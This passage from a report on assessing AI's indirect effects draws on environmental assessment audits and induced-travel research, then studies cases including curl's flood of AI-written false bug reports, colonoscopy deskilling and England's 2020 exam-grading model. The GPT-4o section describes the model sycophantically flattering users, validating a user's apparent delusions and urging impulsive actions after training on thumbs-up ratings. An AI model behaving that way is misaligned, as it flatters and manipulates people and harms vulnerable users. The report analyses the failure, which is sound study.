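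This argument is good when the decision-maker is powerless, but the 2020 regulations turned it into a general rule against considering long causal chains. The Council rejected that reading two years later. It argued that courts limit causation when they award damages because they are deciding who should pay, whereas an assessment is supposed to inform a decision. Climate change and the break-up of habitats are distant or gradual, so a rule against remote effects could exclude some of the most serious harms from assessments. The Council also said it knew of no data showing that studying indirect and cumulative effects necessarily made reviews longer.

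An assessor should care more about how probable a causal chain is, whether she can estimate its effect, and whether anyone reading the assessment could act on it than about how many links it has. *Finch* largely follows the first two of these tests and *Seven County* the third. The number of links seems to be the wrong test. Oil passes through extraction, refining and sale before anyone burns it, but each step is almost certain, so the whole chain is too. A chain of the same length is much less certain if its links are only probable.

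Applied to AI, the comparison between oil and steel supports the developers of base models, because a general-purpose model resembles steel. A hiring screener is more like oil. Its vendor knows how employers will use it and can be fairly confident that some applicants will adapt, but may not know how many. The effect would therefore meet the *Finch* majority's standard of near-certainty more easily than its requirement that effects can be readily estimated.

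The argument from control is weaker for an AI vendor than for the railway board. The board had only the powers that Congress gave it, while a vendor chooses its customers and writes its contracts. The vendor could limit how many employers in one city use the same cut-off, or require employers to have a person read a sample of rejected applications. It can't set these terms for employers that buy from its competitors, just as the bottling company can't control the paper mill.

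## What audits of environmental assessments found

Environmental assessors have a workable method for adding up the effects of several projects on one river. To find out how often assessors use such methods, some researchers count how many finished assessments deal with cumulative effects. Others return to a project after construction to check whether the predictions came true. This takes much more work, and EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only "a handful of studies" that have tried to verify predictions.

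### How many assessments dealt with cumulative effects

A US agency can begin with an "environmental assessment", a preliminary study of whether a project needs a full impact statement. Burris, Knox and colleagues (1997) explain in *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* that the review ends there if the agency expects no significant effects. This stage matters for cumulative effects because a project that contributes a small share of a large harm can easily look insignificant by itself.

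McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, checked 89 preliminary studies against the 1978 federal regulations, which required agencies to consider cumulative effects. Only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative effects. In eight of those 35, the agency stated that there were none but gave no evidence. In another five, it acknowledged a possible effect and called it insignificant, again without evidence. The agency therefore justified its conclusion in at most 22 studies, about a quarter of the total.

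Many of those 22 were probably incomplete too. In 19 studies the agency considered cumulative effects on some resources but not others. In 18 it listed other projects that might add to the harm, but only projects of a similar type, usually in its own area of responsibility. A highway agency that did this would count the other roads through a forest but leave out a nearby quarry. McCold and Holman took all their studies from the first half of 1992, so the figures describe US practice more than thirty years ago.

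Burris and colleagues got a similar result from a smaller sample. Only 14 of 30 preliminary studies mentioned cumulative impacts, and those that did usually had no clear study area, period or method.

Some small projects have no cumulative effects worth discussing, but when an agency doesn't mention any, a reader can't tell whether it looked and found nothing or never looked. Burris and colleagues point out that the agency could simply record that it had considered cumulative effects and judged them insignificant. In *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, Cooper and Canter (1997) reviewed 33 full impact statements and found that documentation had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent.

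The most useful recent audit is *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020). It covers 68 full statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Developers started most of them between 2012 and 2015.

| How the statement dealt with cumulative effects | Share of 68 statements |
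|---|---|
| Gave results but no method | 28% |
| Gave a method, but nothing on how effects interact | 53% |
| Considered effects that add together | 15% |
| Considered effects that amplify or offset each other | 4% |

Every statement therefore mentioned cumulative effects, compared with 39% of the preliminary studies. The comparison isn't fair, because full statements are much longer than preliminary studies and most of the statements came from outside the United States. Still, the main weakness of the statements was that assessors included cumulative effects in the scope but did little to analyze them.

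The 4% figure matters because the combined effect of several stressors often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose warmer water alone kills 10% of a river's young trout and a pollutant alone kills another 10%. Together they might kill 40%, because fish weakened by heat tolerate the pollutant less well. Hiring screeners have a comparable problem, since adding up each employer's rejections doesn't show how many applicants were rejected by all of them.

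Singh and colleagues found that in 19% of the statements, assessors rated effects both before and after mitigation, the measures a developer promises to take to reduce harm. The assessors rated 447 effects as significant before mitigation and proposed measures for them. They rated only 22 as significant after mitigation, so by their own ratings the promised measures would make 95% of these effects insignificant. Yet Singh and colleagues found no statement in which the assessors had evaluated both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. Some of the promises were vague, with phrases such as "where feasible".

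No developer proposed additional mitigation for cumulative effects. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because a developer can only act on land it controls. Most developers would also have seen no need for it, because the median statement reported no significant cumulative effects.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that counts of significant effects may be low because the prospect of an assessment keeps the worst projects from being proposed. But their evidence on mines suggests that at least some of the counts are too low. Nine of the statements concerned mines that could release acidic water, a problem that can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes. In eight of the nine, the assessors considered only short-term risks, mostly no more than four years after closure.

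Canada has required cumulative effects assessment by law since 1995. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006), two specialists with about twenty years' experience of it, argue that the practice does more harm than good, partly because the public may believe that somebody is looking after the environment's long-term health when nobody is. Their explanations are more valuable than this verdict, which they openly base on their careers rather than a formal review and support with few examples.

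One mistake is to conclude that a project with no significant effect by itself can't have a significant cumulative one. Duinker and Greig reject this reasoning with an example in which two projects each take a harmless amount of water but together take too much for the fish. The US preliminary studies are vulnerable to this mistake because their purpose is to filter out projects that look harmless.

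Duinker and Greig also blame incentives. A developer wants approval at the lowest cost, and may reasonably ask why it should have to study other companies' future projects. Even a willing assessor may not get the information, because those companies can keep their plans confidential. Duinker and Greig propose making governments responsible for assessing whole regions. But that may not be enough, since they cite a framework that specialists developed for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in Ontario, which was never put into practice.

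### How often predictions came true

The largest audit of predictions among these studies, the British *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), covered 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. Researchers visited the sites, interviewed people and searched documents to find out what had happened.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
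|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Of the 488 predictions that the auditors could check, almost four-fifths were accurate or nearly so. They could not check the other 377, so the overall share of accurate or nearly accurate predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if all of those were wrong, to 88%, if all were right.

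The auditors couldn't check some predictions, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, or timing. These problems seem more likely to arise with predictions of indirect effects. For example, anyone with a meter can check a prediction of the noise level at a quarry's fence once the machines start, but it is unclear what to measure, or when, to check a prediction that the quarry will change the character of the nearest village. The 488 checkable predictions therefore probably include a disproportionate number about direct effects. The audit's totals do not separate direct from indirect effects, so they can't show whether assessors were worse at predicting the indirect ones.

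Vague wording can also make a prediction look accurate. In the 1980s, auditors checked 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements and found few that were plainly wrong. But only 30% were close to the outcome without qualification, and almost as many were counted as accurate mainly because they were too vague to be proved wrong. A forecast that "traffic may increase somewhat" is true of nearly any new shopping centre. If the forecast were instead that "traffic at the north junction will rise by 10% to 15% within three years", it could turn out to be false, and the council would learn something from the result either way.

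A forecast that nobody can check also can't trigger a response. If a developer has promised to widen the junction once traffic rises by 15%, residents can count cars and hold the developer to the promise, which they couldn't do if the promise only said "somewhat".

The British auditors found only six impacts that no one had predicted, or about one for every five projects, which is their most encouraging result. The American auditors also found few unpredicted impacts. EIANZ likewise concludes from the research that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate it. In this report's terms, identification failures are rare in environmental assessment and estimation failures are common. The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta fit this pattern, since both companies had named the effects in question.

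The figure of six is best read as a minimum, because unpredicted indirect effects are the hardest kind to find. Auditors who visit a quarry will notice a flooded field, but they could easily overlook a shop that closed two towns away because lorries had put off its customers. Slow harms rarely reach the AI Incident Database for the same reason.

### New roads and new traffic

There is much better evidence on one indirect effect, induced travel, which is the extra driving that results when a government widens a busy highway. Traffic at first moves faster, which makes driving more attractive. According to Handy and Volker, transport researchers at the University of California, Davis, people respond in the short term by changing their routes and destinations or making new trips. In the longer term, homes and businesses move, and households may buy more cars. Induced travel is a second-order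 effect because it depends on drivers' responses, and the resulting change in where developers build is arguably third-order.

Researchers measure induced travel as an elasticity, the percentage increase in driving that follows a 1% increase in road space. They measure road space in lane-miles, so ten miles of highway with one new lane in each direction adds 20 lane-miles. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Background on Induced Travel* gives the formula that its online calculator uses:

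Induced driving = percentage increase in lane-miles × existing driving × elasticity

The calculator uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstate highways and 0.75 for other major roads. If a region has 1,000 lane-miles of interstate, on which people drive 6 billion miles a year, and the government adds 20 lane-miles, capacity grows by 2%. The estimate is then 2% × 6 billion × 1.0, or 120 million extra miles a year, with a rough margin of error of 20% either way (96 to 144 million). It applies to the period three to ten years after the lanes open.

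The elasticity largely determines whether the project is worth building:

| Elasticity | Extra driving per year | Driving per lane-mile afterwards | Change in crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.88 million miles | 2.0% less |
| 0.1 | 12 million miles | 5.89 million miles | 1.8% less |
| 0.75 | 90 million miles | 5.97 million miles | 0.5% less |
| 1.0 | 120 million miles | 6.00 million miles | None |

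An assessor who ignores induced travel is using the first row and will report that the new lanes relieve congestion without adding any driving. If the elasticity is 1.0, the average lane ends up as busy as before, and the region gets the exhaust from an extra 120 million miles of driving.

In *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel*, Volker, Lee and Handy (2021) applied the calculator to five highway expansions in California and compared its estimates with those in the official environmental reviews. Two of the reviews did not discuss induced travel. Only three estimated it, and all three estimates were lower than the calculator's. Two were lower by an order of magnitude, as if they had used an elasticity of about 0.1 for an interstate.

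The review of Interstate 405 was one of the two that did not estimate induced travel. The researchers told Streetsblog, in *California Freeway Expansion Projects Induce Travel, and Underestimate Impacts of Additional Driving*, that the draft had ignored the subject. After members of the public raised it, the final version discussed induced travel but did not acknowledge that the project could cause any. The calculator estimated 87.8 million extra miles of driving a year. By a rule of thumb that Streetsblog quotes, that would produce about 41,000 tons of greenhouse gases annually.

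Reviewers who gave far too low a figure for induced travel made an estimation error, while those who said nothing about it probably made an error of scope. People had observed induced travel for more than a century, and it is hard to believe that no highway planner had thought of it.

However, Volker and colleagues compared one estimate with another, not with the driving that followed. Researchers cannot observe induced travel directly because they cannot know how much people would have driven without the new lanes. The comparison therefore depends on the elasticity being accurate, which some practitioners dispute.

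*Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) describes an expert panel that a Southern California planning body convened to discuss the question. The academics mostly accepted an elasticity of 1.0, while the practitioners mostly doubted it. The doubters argued that a regional average can't describe every project, that total driving has been falling in many places, and that older studies found smaller effects. Manville, a professor of urban planning who ran the panel, thinks these objections are weak. Any average has exceptions, but anyone who departs from it should give a specific reason why a project is unusual. Driving can fall overall, for instance in a recession, and still respond strongly to new roads. Many older studies counted traffic only on the new road rather than across the region, or did not properly account for governments building roads where they expect traffic to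 grow.

Manville adds that the figure is not an "ironclad law of nature" and that his own training is closer to the academics'. But the dispute is too small to justify the two lowest estimates. The studies that the National Center for Sustainable Transportation cites for its elasticities have results from 0.66 to 1.34, and even the lowest is more than six times 0.1.

Part of the problem was the reviewers' main tool, the travel demand model, which planners use to forecast traffic by simulating people's trips across a region. Volker and colleagues' full paper, *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process* (2020), explains that these models usually lack some of the feedback loops that produce induced travel. For example, a model might calculate that a wider road saves commuters ten minutes, but not that some of them then move to a cheaper house twenty miles further out. Manville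 reports that even people who work with the models generally accept that the models underestimate induced travel.

California's choice of measure made the problem worse. For decades, reviewers judged a road project mainly by how much delay it caused or removed. Most wider roads reduce delay at first, so reviewers had little reason to study what drivers would do later. The state has since made miles driven its main measure, and its transport department recommends the calculator. Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, found that planners who adjust a traffic model's results against a benchmark can get estimates similar to the calculator's, although reviewers should check that they have.

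Better estimates of the harm have not settled what to do about it. A California agency that wants to add lanes may now have to offset the extra driving, for instance by paying for light rail or affordable housing. Manville doubts that many of the accepted measures reduce driving, so the state could add the lanes and still get the extra traffic. Similarly, the assessors whose work Singh and colleagues studied declared 425 significant effects insignificant based on untested promises.

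Researchers have produced usable estimates of induced travel, an indirect effect that depends on millions of people's decisions about where to drive and live. This is evidence that indirect effects are not always too speculative to estimate. Researchers could make these estimates because governments had built many roads and kept records of the traffic. The reviews still got induced travel wrong after much of this research existed.

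### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI assessors are probably worse placed than environmental assessors to predict indirect effects before launch, but better placed to measure them soon afterwards.

The findings about incentives carry over to AI most easily because they don't depend on the type of project. A company that wants to launch a screener has the same reason as a mining company to look only briefly at cumulative effects and to be optimistic about its safeguards. It may also have fewer people to convince, since a mine usually needs a permit and most software doesn't. If regulators only add a heading for cumulative effects to an AI template, the record from environmental assessment suggests that many companies will fill it in with very little analysis.

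AI assessors should not be expected to match the British record of only six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects. A quarry assessor can read about hundreds of earlier quarries, but the first assessors of AI cover-letter tools had no earlier tools to learn from. Later assessors will have some, so this disadvantage should shrink for familiar uses such as hiring, though not for new ones.

AI assessors also lack baselines. The study behind the interstate elasticity used data from 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. The nearest equivalent for hiring comes from eight months of data on one platform, where Cui and colleagues found that tailored cover letters became a much weaker predictor of employers' replies. That finding is too narrow to use as an elasticity for the whole labour market. If researchers wait until most applicants use AI, better figures will be hard to get because there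 will be few places left to measure hiring without it.

AI systems often have no fixed site, which makes it harder for outsiders to correct an assessment. People who live beside a highway know where it is, and can object to the plan and sometimes sue. In California, the only two reviews that analysed induced travel in detail did so in response to public comments. A hiring screener affects applicants in many cities, who may not know that software screened them. They have no draft to comment on, and a court can't easily review an assessment that a company was never obliged to write.

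Frequent updates also make forecasts about AI systems hard to check. A highway is much the same ten years after it opens, so an auditor can check a ten-year forecast. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and one for its next model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. An auditor will never be able to check a forecast of what one of those models will do to the job market by 2030, because other models will have replaced it. But a developer could forecast the effects of a particular use, such as scoring CVs, instead of a particular version. Applicants will probably adapt to AI scoring whichever model does it, and an auditor could still check that prediction after five updates.

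Software is easier to withdraw than physical projects. Nobody can recover acid that has leaked from a mine, and governments don't build highways for six-month trials. A vendor can try its hiring screener with a few employers first, so a poor forecast does less harm, as long as the vendor acts before habits change across the market.

Usage data may be an even bigger advantage. Transport researchers need elaborate statistics to estimate how much people would have driven without a new road, but a software company can often measure a feature's effect by randomly choosing which users get it, as TikTok did with about 10% of its users.

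This kind of experiment can miss effects that spread beyond the people who use the feature. On Freelancer.com, employers also lost trust in letters that workers had written without the AI tool. Comparing workers who had the tool with workers who didn't would have missed much of that loss, because it affected both groups. The company could instead have given the tool to everyone in twenty occupations and to nobody in twenty others, then compared how employers treated letters in each group. The separation would be imperfect because some workers apply in several occupations, but it would be far better than anything available to a highway planner.

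However, the company would have to want to know whether its forecasts were accurate. California's calculator uses traffic data that the state collects, and anyone can use the calculator to challenge an official estimate. A vendor owns its records, so outsiders could check its forecasts only if it shared some of those records and made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "fewer than 10% of applicants will submit coached answers in the first year".

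## Cases in which downstream harms were missed

Few AI developers publish forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, so most of what outsiders know about missed harms comes from cases bad enough that someone investigated them. The four cases below concern a chatbot update, a flood of false security reports, doctors who worked with AI, and a statistical model that graded school-leavers.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

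On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a report from a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

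OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Internal experts' impressions of the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

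None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a rule against it.

The cause was probably a combination of small changes. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

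The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A review needs at least one measure that developers have not trained the model to improve. The experts' impressions were such a measure, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

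By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. This suggests that a developer can correct a first-order effect quickly, at least when it is obvious from the model's replies.

"Scope failure" seems to describe this case best, because the release review had no test for a risk that staff already knew about. OpenAI also overrode its testers, which looks a little like a response failure, but the testers had reported unease about tone and style, and nobody seems to have told the company that the update was dangerous. This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Georgetown Law's open questions include who approved the launch and what internal documents show about what the company knew of the risk.

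### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The rollback did not address the larger problem of people becoming dependent on chatbots. In its account of the update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This was a second-order effect, since users had changed what they did with the product as they got used to it. Tests based on how people used the previous version would tend to miss such a change.

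In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so each figure represents roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement could change the estimates considerably. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in a crisis may turn to whatever they already use.

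An experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI provides somewhat better evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

People's attachment also made the model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. In April it had withdrawn a version that was less than a week old without such difficulty. This is roughly what Collingridge's dilemma would predict, and it suggests that software becomes harder to change once people rely on it.

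In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, some over deaths and others over delusions or breakdowns. It is hard to prove what caused an individual's death, and OpenAI's percentages can't establish it. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its staff to testify, which could show whether the company had foreseen the harm.

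### False security reports and curl's bug bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software depends on it. Like many software projects, it had a "bug bounty", a programme that paid people who found security flaws. This works as long as the people who send reports have usually found something.

Language models changed the incentives for submitting reports. Suppose a worthless but plausible report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, so it earns its sender $10 on average. Almost nobody would spend a day writing one for that, but sending dozens makes sense if a chatbot can write each in two minutes. The project's volunteers still have to read each report carefully, because it could describe a real flaw.

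Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that the project was getting about two security reports a week. About a fifth were AI-generated nonsense, and only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, which adds up to between 3 and 24 hours of work a week for a security team of seven.

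LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg told etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown".

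The false reports were a second-order effect of AI models, and the end of the bounty was a small third-order effect, because an institution changed in response. It is less clear whether curl is worse off overall, because AI also helps people find real flaws. Stenberg knows of over a hundred useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to a passage quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, supported ending the payments.

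This was mainly a failure of scope, because a typical pre-deployment review would not have covered this harm. When developers assess a model's effect on cybersecurity, they mainly ask whether it could help someone find and exploit real flaws. False reports come from weak models that write convincingly, and these do well on that test because they can't find real flaws. The people harmed are neither the developer's customers nor the subjects of any decision by the model, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model accounted for only some of the reports.

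Stenberg first complained publicly about such reports in January 2024, two years before he ended the bounty. Chatbots were already in wide use by then, so his complaint does not show that anyone could have foreseen the problem before the first chatbots came out. However, developers released many more models over those two years and could have taken the problem into account. The same mechanism affected cover letters on Freelancer.com. An assessor who asked which institutions depend on text taking effort to write might have thought of both cases.

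### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points.

Those trials compared procedures with and without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who get used to the AI do worse when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors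 worked in both periods.

| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, ordinary trials could be misleading. A trial run only after AI was introduced would have found that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both rates were lower than before. The more the tool weakened doctors' unaided performance, the better it would look in such a trial. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this might explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the study does not show that patients examined with AI were worse off than before.

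It is also uncertain whether AI caused the fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could mean that those initial rates were unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so it is unclear how much the fall mattered for patients' health.

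A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
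|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse once the AI was gone. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of about two. The two studies also tested slightly different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Perhaps people concentrate less when they expect the help to return, though neither study tested this.

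The evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about deskilling in a 2019 guideline, two years before the Polish centres installed the tool. Yet when Budzyń and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024, they found warnings but no original research on the risk. If the harm is real, the trials were too narrow, because they measured how well doctors performed with the tool but not how using it affected their unaided performance. Clinics already recorded detection rates, so with little extra work they could have compared doctors' unaided rates before and after the tool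 arrived.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed a statistical model to produce grades instead. Ofqual said the model used no artificial intelligence. The case is still useful because Ofqual used the model to make decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, assessed its effects on different groups, and published much of the analysis.

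Teachers graded and ranked the students in each subject. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students would get each grade, based on the school's past results and on how this year's students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had got an A* in physics for three years, and this year's class had similar earlier results, the model would probably predict no A* grades, so the top-ranked student couldn't get one, whatever grade her teachers had given her.

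Ofqual had a reason not to accept the teachers' grades unadjusted. According to its results-day report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. The model lowered 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%.

*Equality impact assessment* (Lee and Walter, 2020) reviewed research on whether teachers' predictions are biased, for example by ethnicity or social background. The regulator, Ofqual (2020), said in a public summary of its data protection assessment that it had tested the model for discriminatory effects. On results day it reported that it had found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

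Critics pointed out that the model had lowered poorer students' grades more often, but this is not strong evidence of unfairness. The share of students with a grade C or above fell between teachers' grades and final grades by 10.4 percentage points for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.3 for those from higher ones. Lee and Walter had found signs that teachers over-predict more for disadvantaged students, and if so, an accurate correction would be larger for them. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later announcement of its research, also concluded that students from poorer families had been treated fairly.

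The complaint about private schools was better founded. The model could not reliably predict grades in small classes, which are more common in private schools, so it gave more weight to teachers' grades there. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that the regulator had known about the problem with small classes, and that using teachers' grades alone would have given private schools an even bigger advantage.

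Taylor also explained why results can look fair on average but not individually. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day and get a B. The model had to assign those 200 Bs without anyone sitting an exam. The number of Bs is the same, but a student who writes a poor exam can at least see why she missed her grade, whereas without exams all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students.

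Students got their A-level results on 13 August, and the public reaction was so strong that Ofqual decided three days later to issue the teachers' grades instead. The lowered grades were a first-order effect, and the protests and the reversal were second-order effects. Official wariness of algorithms was arguably a third-order effect. When the education secretary announced the plan for 2021, he said the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". In its review of the affair, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation expressed concern that public bodies would avoid statistical models in future even where they would be useful.

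In July 2020, MPs on the education committee warned that the grading system risked "inaccuracy and bias" (Schools Week, *Grading system risks ‘inaccuracy and bias’ against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn*). The committee's chair repeated the warning the day before the results, saying he feared "a huge social injustice" (Halfon, 2020). Scotland had already abandoned the grades from its own model after a public outcry. Ofqual also knew that the model could underrate exceptional students at schools with weak records, but said it could not identify them reliably without human judgement, and left most such cases to appeals.

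The equality assessments were probably right about whether the model treated groups differently, but they did not cover how a student would react to losing a university place because of her school's past results. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that staff had reviewed few individual results before release. It described the concern about students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions as "predictable".

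But Ofqual had thought about public acceptance separately. Taylor said that it had known from the start how hard it would be to win public support, and that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept the model. Ofqual's part is therefore mainly an estimation failure. The government's part is closer to a response failure. Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them. Ministers instead chose calculated grades, Ofqual's third and least preferred option, though they may have had good public health reasons for cancelling the exams.

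| Case | Main assessment beforehand | Earliest warning described above | Best-fitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Offline, safety, hands-on and A/B tests | OpenAI's own discussions of sycophancy | Scope |
| curl's bug bounty | Reviews of models' hacking ability | Stenberg, January 2024 | Scope |
| Colonoscopy | Randomised trials of doctors using AI | Professional guideline, 2019 | Scope, if the harm is real |
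| Exam grades | Equality and data protection assessments | Ofqual's own concerns, early 2020 | Estimation, and partly response |

In each case somebody named the risk well before the events that drew attention to it. This fits what the European Commission alleged about TikTok and Meta, and what auditors found in environmental assessments. Cases in which nobody identified the risk seem uncommon, at least among the harms that people later study. More often the person who knew about the effect wasn't running the tests, or the tests measured something else.

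### Effects that developers named in advance

Leaving known risks out of assessments may be the usual problem, but harms can also occur when an assessment includes them. The overreliance section of OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 warned that users might trust the model too much, overlook its mistakes and lose skills of their own, and that the problem would probably grow as models became more capable and more widely used. Courts in several countries have since penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, so at least part of this warning came true.

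OpenAI took modest action after identifying overreliance as a risk. It advised developers who built products on GPT-4 to explain the model's limits to users, and it trained the model to express more caution. It acknowledged that the added caution might backfire, because people could come to trust a model that sounds careful. None of these measures depended on how much overreliance occurred after launch, and OpenAI set no level of overreliance at which it would do more.

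The GPT-4o system card is a closer test because it concerns the model that OpenAI later had to roll back. In August 2024 the company reported that some testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. It warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need less human contact, which is a second-order effect. It also said long use might change social norms, a third-order effect, and promised further study.

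| Date | What OpenAI did about emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Named the risk in the GPT-4o system card |
| May 2025 | Said its research on the subject was not yet part of the deployment process |
| October 2025 | Said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models |
| September 2026 | Reported results on emotional reliance in the GPT-6 Astra system card |

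Fourteen months after the risk appeared in a system card, OpenAI committed to testing every new model for it. In the meantime, the company launched the sycophantic update, and the first lawsuits followed. The early warning had some value, since OpenAI had researchers working on the subject, and the experiment with MIT came out a month before the update. But the timing suggests that public pressure did more than the warning to change how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. A system card can name an indirect effect without giving anyone the job of measuring it or the authority to delay a launch over it.

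This looks like a failure to respond quickly enough, although OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't yet know how to test for emotional reliance. Sycophancy was easier to test for, and Georgetown Law points to public sets of test questions, including one from Anthropic, that were available before the update.

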